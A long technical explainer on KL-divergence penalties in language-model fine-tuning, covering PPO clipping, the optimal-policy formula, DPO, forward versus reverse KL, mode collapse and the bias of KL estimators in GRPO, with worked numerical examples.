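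The text was fluent, so the penalty had worked as designed. It preserves fluency but doesn't keep the policy to what the labellers wanted, because the log ratio depends only on the two models' probabilities. Even a fairly tight KL limit allows such a result. Suppose the reference model writes an explicit continuation once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always writes one, but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among explicit continuations, has a KL divergence from it of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. That is within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text. The outcome of the bug is what the formula predicts, though their account describes a single run and gives no measurements.

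### PPO's limit on each update

PPO's own limit on how far an update can move the policy is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. PPO collects a batch of responses and then makes several updates from that same batch. If the policy changes too much in the process, the batch no longer shows how the current policy behaves. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. For each token, let q be its new probability divided by its probability when the program collected the batch, and let A be the advantage, which is how much better things went than the value head predicted. PPO maximises the average of:

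min [q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function replaces any q outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% brings no further gain, though the probability can still rise past that point.

The starting point then moves to the updated policy, and the next batch has its own 20% limit. A token with a probability of 0.25 could rise to 0.30, 0.36, 0.432 and then 0.518 over four batches without passing the limit in any of them. Its log ratio to a reference model that still gives it 0.25 would grow from 0 to 0.729.

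| | KL penalty in the reward | PPO's clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | a frozen reference model | the policy that generated the current batch |
| The comparison point changes | usually never during a run | with every batch |
| Main purpose | to keep the score valid and the text natural | to keep each update stable |
| Setting in Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs | β = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |

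The confusion arises partly because one version of PPO also uses a KL penalty, with a weight called β and a controller that adjusts it. Schulman and colleagues double β if an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halve it if the update moves the policy less than the target divided by 1.5. But they measure this distance from the policy just before the update, and they tried targets between 0.003 and 0.03 nats per action, compared with about 0.4 nats per token for Ziegler and colleagues (10 nats over 24 tokens). Even the guide by Huang and colleagues mistakenly describes Ziegler's controller as measuring distance from "the previous policy" rather than from the reference model.

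Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with the KL penalty on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at its best setting and the KL version 0.74, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. This isn't a reason to drop the KL penalty in RLHF, because the experiments used neither a reference model nor a learned reward. The two versions may also be more alike than they look, since Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample has exactly the same gradient as clipping.

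He and colleagues argue that clipping and the reference penalty increasingly conflict during training. Clipping keeps the updated policy close to the current one, while the reference penalty keeps it close to the original model, and the region that satisfies both shrinks as the current policy moves away from the original model. They tested a version of PPO with two KL penalties, one toward the current policy and one toward the original model. A language-model judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 58.5% of the time, or 60.4% when the new version also kept clipping. The new version also earned more reward than ordinary PPO at a given distance from the original model.

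The gains support combining the two penalties, but the explanation is less convincing. The clipping range moves with the policy, so it slows the policy's change without limiting where the policy can end up. A large enough reward can always outweigh the reference penalty. He et al. also prove that their pair of penalties is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the original and current models, so the improvement may come from letting the reference move.

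## The policy that a KL penalty aims at

For a given reward model, reference model and β, exactly one policy gets the highest possible value of the penalised objective. A short formula gives it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), so higher-scoring responses gain more. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

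### Deriving the optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation, which they credit to earlier work. For a single prompt, training maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of:

r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, which leaves the average of:

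ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominators must add up to one for this to be a KL divergence, but they add up to Z. Dividing each of them by Z gives π* and leaves a term −ln Z, so the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

Multiplying by −β again gives an identity that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses to compare policies:

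average score − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side describes training as trading score against distance from the reference model, while the right side describes it as only reducing the distance to a fixed target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* adds that this holds only if the objective includes the KL penalty, which much recent training on checkable answers leaves out.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives 0.7, 0.544 and 2.009, which add up to 3.252. Dividing each product by that sum gives the second row of the table.

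| Policy | Response A (score 0) | Response B (score 1) | Response C (score 3) | Average score | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.215 | 0.167 | 0.618 | 2.02 | 0.84 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.949 | 2.88 | 2.01 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty is 2.02 − 0.84 = 1.18, which equals ln 3.252. The same quantity is 3 − ln 10 = 0.70 for a policy that always gives response C, and 0.50 for the reference model.

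### What follows from the formula

Z cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

ln [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Under the target policy, the log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities is the log of that ratio under the reference model plus the difference in their scores divided by β. The two responses are equally probable when these terms cancel. In the example, response C overtakes A once β falls below 3/ln 7, or 1.54, and B overtakes A below 1/ln 3.5, or 0.80, so A is more probable than B at β = 1 but less probable at β = 0.5.

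A response to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, because zero times any factor is zero. This limit is less important in practice because a language-model head gives every token at least some probability. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a factor of 10²⁰ to become as probable as one that is almost certain, and at β = 0.05 a score advantage of 2.3 is enough to provide it. The optimum can thus favour text that the reference model would almost never write, although training may never sample such text.

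As β falls towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for the highest score, it divides the probability among them in the same proportions as the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* works through a case with five answers. Three are right and have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. In the limit, their probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and those of the two wrong answers fall to zero.

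A real network may be unable to represent that limit, and then a small β can push it towards a much narrower policy. The paper compares two imperfect policies for the same five answers. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its right answers as the ideal policy does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With these figures, the varied policy scores higher on the objective when β is above about 0.064. Below that, the narrow policy scores higher because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of nearly all the variety.

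### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a distribution over texts before any evidence about what people want. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example with β = 1, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 7. The evidence favours C by a factor of 20.09, so the posterior odds are 2.87 to 1.

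Without the KL term, the objective is only the average score, and the best policy gives the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and attribute it to the objective. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent it, and a chatbot that always gave the one best sentence would still be a poor chatbot. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation and code. They concede that a single best output may be enough for translation or summarisation, but a full distribution still lets engineers measure the model's uncertainty.

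They also give a reason to think that the method works because it matches a distribution. Maximising reward without the KL term leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalised training. From this they conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem.

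The argument explains the form of the penalty better than its size. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss gives a response with reward r a strength of eʳ, so at β = 1 the optimum multiplies each reference probability by that strength. At β = 0.05, it multiplies by the strength to the twentieth power, which amounts to counting the same evidence twenty times, and Bayes' rule doesn't justify that. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in Anthropic's experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

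### How close training gets

Under the Bayesian reading, training can fail because the target policy is bad or because the trained policy falls short of a good target. Ziegler and colleagues measured this shortfall in their experiment with the sentiment classifier, where they knew the true reward. They sampled many continuations from the 124-million-parameter reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β). The weighted average reward estimates the optimal policy's expected reward. They repeated this for a range of β and compared the estimates with the rewards of trained policies at the same KL divergence.

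After 2 million episodes, the number used in the main experiments, the trained policies' reward was clearly below the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. A policy's final behaviour therefore depends on when training stops as well as on β, and ordinary runs may not reach the policy that the formula describes.

The check works only fairly close to the reference model. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, tens of thousands of samples per prompt might include only one or two responses typical of the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly compute the estimate at larger divergences, where their policies earned still higher rewards.

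### Recovering the reward from the policy

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

For response C at β = 1, this is ln (0.618/0.1) + ln 3.252 = 1.82 + 1.18 = 3, the original score. For a real prompt, nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. Substituting the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

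loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β ln [π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)])

This is the DPO loss that GRM uses to protect its hidden states. In DPO, it trains the policy itself, without a separate reward head. The implicit reward is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. DPO trains with only the policy and the frozen reference model, without a reward model, a value network or any sampling.

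β still sets how far the policy moves. A 73% preference again calls for a gap of 1, so with β = 0.1 the log ratios must differ by 10 nats, and the policy has to raise the odds of the preferred response about 22,000-fold. With unanimous labels, which have no best gap, β no longer sets a limit.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, so the difference must come from how closely each approaches it, which fits the gap Ziegler and colleagues found. On Reddit summaries, human judges preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. When the team applied both policies to news articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The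 largest models had 6 billion parameters, and the team left open whether a slight decline late in one run was overoptimisation.

The implicit reward can generalise worse than an ordinary linear head. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the two using the same language models, data and loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, with four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrased responses to new prompts, the linear head was right 100% of the time and the implicit reward 1.9% of the time, far worse than guessing.

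The difference arises because a head computes its score from the hidden state, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The implicit reward is β times a sum of per-token log ratios, and raising the probability of one word can take probability from its synonyms. But the linear head's advantage is narrower than that experiment suggests. When the researchers trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, the implicit reward did as well or better.

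Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The paper tests this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. The implicit reward model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the linear head, but never produced a correct one. This also means that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what a DPO policy will write.

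Rafailov and colleagues' proof assumes that the network can represent any policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when it can't, DPO fits the closest reward the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The result can reverse some preferences and lower the average reward, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

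Keeping a separate reward model is not always safer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses a case where the reward model is too limited to express the true reward but the policy could express the best behaviour. The two-stage method then loses information when it fits the reward and can't recover it later. However, DPO's network has more to learn, because it has to capture the value of each next token as well as the quality of the finished response.

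### Reverse and forward KL

Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the model can only represent a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because the reverse KL heavily penalises probability placed between the peaks. The forward KL heavily penalises missing a peak, so minimising it stretches the curve over both. Lambert sees mode-seeking as an advantage for preserving old skills. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL and can pull probability away from old skills to cover new data, while reinforcement learning can shift towards a high-scoring region and leave the old skills alone.

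GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this picture is a poor guide to KL-penalised training. A network flexible enough to match both peaks would reach the same target with either divergence. Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does something else: it changes the target. The optimum becomes:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the three responses in the earlier example, the two penalties give these optima:

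| β | Reverse KL penalty: A, B, C | Forward KL penalty: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215, 0.167, 0.618 | 0.222, 0.093, 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.016, 0.035, 0.949 | 0.114, 0.049, 0.837 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.023, 0.010, 0.967 |

At β = 1 the forward penalty concentrates more probability on the top response than the reverse penalty does, and at smaller values it concentrates less. Under both penalties, the policy collapses onto the top response as β approaches zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward penalty, the total probability of all strategies except the top one is at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the top strategy's reference probability and Δ is its lead in score over the runner-up. At β = 0.1 in the example, this limit is 0.045 and the actual probability is 0.033. The probability of the other strategies shrinks in proportion to β under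 a forward penalty but exponentially under a reverse penalty, so the choice of penalty can still make a large practical difference.

Experimental results differ on whether a forward or reverse KL penalty is better. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) trained models on problems with checkable answers and measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@k fell with a reverse penalty and with no penalty. The reverse-penalty model settled on one style of solution, while the forward-penalty model kept several. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the reverse penalty better for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers too random. The two results are compatible if the first reflects whether a model can find an answer in many attempts and the second reflects whether it can do so in few.

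Minimising a forward KL towards the target π* differs from adding a forward penalty towards the reference model. It amounts to supervised training on samples from π*, which are hard to obtain. A rough substitute is to train only on a model's high-scoring samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL and approximates the forward KL towards π* within each group of sampled responses.

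### Why variety disappears

GX-Chen and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the target policy itself. One cause is a small β. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a score advantage of 0.1 makes one response e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as probable as another that is equally probable under the reference model. A learned reward model almost never gives two good answers exactly the same score, so the target in effect puts all its probability on a single answer.

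The other cause applies when all correct answers score 1. Their scores then cancel in the ratio formula, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model at any β. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, most often 1, which the original model was more likely to output. This supports their practical point but not their whole explanation. By their formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed where it started, and some runs settled on 2 even though the original model was less likely to output it. Something in the training process must also have narrowed the output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode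 Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a related conclusion for training on average reward alone, where the objective causes collapse even under idealised learning.

Even so, removing the penalty would not necessarily help. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without a KL term. A penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy, and was worth having only if the base model was already reasonably capable.

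GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward so that the target has the variety they want. Their method, MARA, picks out the responses that score above a threshold and takes the one the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, z. Every other response y above the threshold gets a new reward:

r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The rarer a good response is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. If β = 0.1 and two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 6 ≈ 0.18, which makes the two equally probable in the target policy. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often.

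The gains were less clear on open-ended chat. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with MARA and with the ordinary version of the same algorithm, then scored the answers with a reward model not used in training. MARA with a reverse KL penalty averaged 1.45 and the ordinary version 1.28, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the margin of error, and a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

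MARA also removes some of the KL penalty's protection against unusual text, because its bonus cancels the penalty's π_ref(y) term above the threshold. This does little harm when a program can check the answer. But if a learned reward head wrongly scores a strange response above the threshold, that response gets the same target probability as a good one.

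## Estimating the KL divergence during training

The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could give. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of 1,024 tokens, each prompt has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible responses, so training programs estimate the divergence from a few samples. They also have to calculate how to change the policy's weights to reduce the divergence, and a formula that estimates the divergence correctly on average can still change the weights in the wrong direction.

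### Three estimates from one sample

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates that need only one sampled response. Earlier formulas used ρ for the reference model. Here ρ is a ratio, the reference model's probability for the response divided by the policy's:

- k1 = −ln ρ
- k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

k1 is the log ratio in PPO's penalty. k3 adds ρ − 1 to it, which makes no difference on average. Multiplying each of the policy's probabilities by ρ gives the reference model's probabilities, and those add up to one, so the average of ρ is one.

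The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which the true divergence is 0.144 nats.

| Answer | Policy | Reference | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | | | 1 | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, while k2 is 12% too high. But a single k1 sample is either 0.693 or −0.405, and neither is close to the truth. A single k3 sample is within 0.05 of it either way. k3 is also never negative, because ln ρ is never larger than ρ − 1.

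Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times. When the true divergence was 0.5, the standard deviation of k1 was twice the true value and that of k3 was 1.7 times. On average, k2 was 0.2% too high in the first case and 25% too high in the second. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

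k3 does badly when the policy rarely gives a response that the reference model often gives. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in 10 attempts and the policy once in 10,000. Then ρ is 1,000 and k3 is 992. A batch of 4,000 samples will miss this response two times out of three, which makes the estimate too low, and will otherwise include it and produce a very high estimate.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this problem in a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave a divergence of 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The large k3 values came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the trained one almost never did. They attribute k3's lower average to numerical instability, though missing rare samples would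 also lower it. They computed ρ for whole responses, whereas most training programs compute it token by token. This keeps the ratios smaller, so k3 may be less erratic there.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO puts the penalty in the reward, which it treats as a fixed number when it adjusts each token's probability.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of PPO that has no value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each question, so it didn't have to train a value network about the size of the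 policy.

Penalties on individual tokens would complicate the advantages, so GRPO leaves the penalty out of the reward. It puts the penalty in the loss, where the program differentiates it directly. For each token, GRPO maximises:

PPO's clipped term − β × k3

Here ρ comes from the two models' probabilities for that token alone. DeepSeek set β to 0.04.

This arrangement also changes the effect of β. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it makes the differences between them ten times as large but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GRPO's penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on questions where the responses all score about the same.

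### Why an unbiased value can have a biased gradient

When the policy's weights change, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons. The value of k for each response changes, and the policy also samples different responses. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights:

∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of (k × ∇ln π)

Part of the gradient may be missing whether a program puts the KL estimate k in the loss or in the reward. In the loss, k contributes only the average of ∇k, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. In the reward, it contributes only the average of k × ∇ln π, because reinforcement learning treats the reward as fixed.

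The gradient of k1 is ∇ln π, since the reference model doesn't change. Its average over the policy's responses is the sum of π × ∇ln π, which equals the sum of ∇π. This sum is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, and putting k1 in the reward supplies the whole gradient of the KL divergence.

The gradient of k2 is k1 × ∇ln π, which is the same term k1 contributes when used in the reward. Putting k2 in the loss therefore gives the correct gradient, even though k2 gives the wrong value for the KL divergence.

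For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − ρ) × ∇ln π. The ∇ln π term averages to zero, as it did for k1, leaving the average of −ρ × ∇ln π. Multiplying by ρ turns an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference model's, so the result is the average of −∇ln π over the reference model's responses, which is the gradient of the forward KL. The program therefore trains against the forward KL while reporting an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL.

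Tang and Munos (2025) derive all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, although they call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the reverse KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions.

The yes-or-no example shows how large the errors can be. The reference model still answers "yes" 25% of the time. The table shows how strongly each method pulls the log-odds of "yes" back toward the reference model when β = 1.

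| Method | Policy answers "yes" 50% of the time | Policy answers "yes" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient | 0.275 | 0.297 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.275 | 0.297 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.275 | 0.297 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.353 |

With k3 in the loss, the pull toward the reference model is nearly right while the policy is close to that model, but more than twice as strong as it should be when the probability of "yes" is 90%. With k3 in the reward, the pull is too weak at 50%, and above about 63% it reverses, moving the policy further away. At 90%, k3 is 0.56 for "yes" and 4.49 for "no", so the penalty for "no" is eight times as large, even though the policy already gives that answer too rarely. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, which at 90% is −0.353 + 0.650 = 0.297.

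Tang and Munos argue that k3 in the loss works as a penalty only by accident. Schulman added ρ − 1 to reduce the noise, and could have added any multiple λ of it without biasing the estimate. In the loss, however, the strength of the penalty is proportional to λ, so λ = 2 would double the penalty and λ = 0 would remove it.

### Effects on later tokens

Most programs that put the penalty in the loss compute it token by token, which leaves out another part of the gradient. Suppose the policy and the reference model both begin a response with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. After A, their continuations diverge by 2 nats, and after B they are identical. The divergence is 1 nat on average, and the policy could reduce it by choosing A less often. A token-level loss doesn't push the policy to do this, because the two models agree on the first token. PPO does, because it adds up the penalties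 from each token onward.

The match between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward therefore holds only if the program computes k2 from the log ratio of the whole response. Tang and Munos also point out that the gradient of k3 in a token-level loss isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The policy generates the beginning of each response, and only the next token is averaged over the reference model's probabilities. The optimal policy for a forward KL penalty, described in the previous section, is exact for a single choice but only roughly approximates GRPO's target for longer text.

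### What happens in training

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a choice among 100 options, where they could compute the right answer. With k1 in the loss, the divergence from the target rose over time, probably because the noise made the policy drift. When they added a reward, k3 in the loss led the policy to the forward KL optimum instead of the intended one.

The difference was harder to see in a language model that stayed close to its reference. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on mathematics problems with a reward for answers that matched the solution. At β = 0.001, training with k3 in the loss gave about the same reward as training with the correct token-level gradient at any given KL divergence. Training with k1 in the loss gave the least reward.

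The choice of gradient mattered much more when the two models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one purely by minimising the KL divergence between them. With k3 in the loss, the divergence hardly fell. It fell steadily with the correct token-level gradient, and faster still when the gradient included the effects on later tokens.

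In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy wrote five responses to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Shah and colleagues left out k2 because they considered only unbiased estimates in common use.

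| Estimate and placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| k1 in the loss | biased (zero on average) | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | biased | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | biased (forward KL for each token) | stable |

k1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty, and it did in the stable runs. The extra noise seems to have destabilised the others. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, while the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about 0.1. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes a similar failure in diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the policy improved at first and then collapsed, as the estimated divergence fell far below zero. A program can keep lowering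 k1 on its sampled responses by making those responses less probable.

k3 in the reward caused a partial or complete collapse at every β that Shah and colleagues tried. They suggest that the gradient's high bias and variance were responsible. The reversed pull in the yes-or-no example may be part of the reason, since a policy that has moved far enough would then get a reward for moving further.

Of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward gave better final scores than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the scores were 6.2% higher on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. These are relative gains, so a 6% gain could mean a score of 53% rather than 50%.

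In a shorter experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct. This setup did about as well as k1 in the reward, and both did better than k3 in the loss alone. The problem with GRPO's penalty therefore appears to be its gradient, not k3 as an estimate.

It is less clear that the direction of the gradient explains the gap in scores. The comparisons used the same β for each method, but k3 in the loss can penalize the policy much more strongly than k1 in the reward at the same β. Larger values of β lowered the scores of both methods, so k3 in the loss may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. Tang and Munos compared the methods at equal KL divergence and found little difference, though they used a far smaller β and compared only training reward. Shah and colleagues found that k3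 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, while k1 in the reward left the policy with less entropy, but they say neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

These mathematics runs show how the choice of estimate affects stability and accuracy. Because they all used checkable answers, they don't show whether the choice of estimate changes how quickly a policy exploits a faulty reward head.

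### Samples from an older policy

The gradients above assume that the current policy generated the responses. DeepSeek's original GRPO runs met this condition because they made only one update per batch. When a program makes several updates per batch, the samples are out of date after the first update.

PPO and GRPO adjust for sampling tokens from the old policy by multiplying each token's advantage by q, the ratio of new to old probability in PPO's clipping rule. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO leaves q out of its KL penalty, and proposes using q × k3 instead.

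Multiplying by q also repairs the forward KL problem. By the product rule:

∇(q × k3) = q × k3 × ∇ln π + q × (1 − ρ) × ∇ln π = q × k1 × ∇ln π

This is the correct reverse KL gradient for the token, adjusted for the old sample. It helps even on the first update, when q equals 1 for every token. The value of q has no effect then, but its gradient supplies the term that automatic differentiation would otherwise miss.

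DeepSeek made this change when training a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for which it also varied the strength of the penalty by domain. It was concerned about tokens that the current policy makes far less probable than the reference model does. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model, 0.01 under the old policy, and 0.001 under the current policy. GRPO's original penalty multiplies ∇ln π by 1 − 500, or −499, while the corrected penalty multiplies it by 0.1 × (−6.21), or −0.62. Both raise the token's probability, but the original pushes about 800 times as strongly, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. DeepSeek reports that the correction made training more stable.

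Zhang and colleagues' full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, another training algorithm, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. The method also has its own form of clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the missing q.

The correction covers one token at a time, but the older policy also generated all the tokens before it. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased adjustment needs the product of the ratios for every token so far. That product can grow quickly. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 2% more probable, the product is about 400 million. Programs leave some bias in the estimate to avoid such extreme weights. k2 in the loss is also biased on old samples, though *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes its bias as generally smaller than that of k1 or k3.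 The paper proposes a hybrid with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. Only the gradient affects the model's parameters, so the hybrid trains the policy exactly as k2 would and uses k3 only to report the divergence.

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of old samples using asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the policy generates responses while the current one trains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and three levels of delay between the two copies. The ranking was the same as before. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same pattern on MATH, and of the two stable methods, k1 in the reward again had the better final scores. Since no method has an unbiased gradient in this setting, a somewhat biased penalty can evidently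 still keep training stable.

### Using every possible next token

Using the probabilities of all possible next tokens can also make an estimate less noisy. The language-model head computes all of these probabilities, but k1, k2 and k3 use only the probability of the token the policy sampled. Amini and colleagues compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then add up the results. For GPT-2, the divergence at each position is a sum of 50,257 terms, one for each token in the vocabulary.

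In the yes-or-no example, this method gives 0.144 every time. In longer text, the total still depends on which response the policy samples, because each token affects what the models predict next. The technique, known as Rao–Blackwellisation, replaces a random quantity with its average, given what is already known. The estimate is unbiased, can't be negative, and never has a higher variance than k1. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had already used the same calculation to measure how far trained policies had moved, though not to train them.

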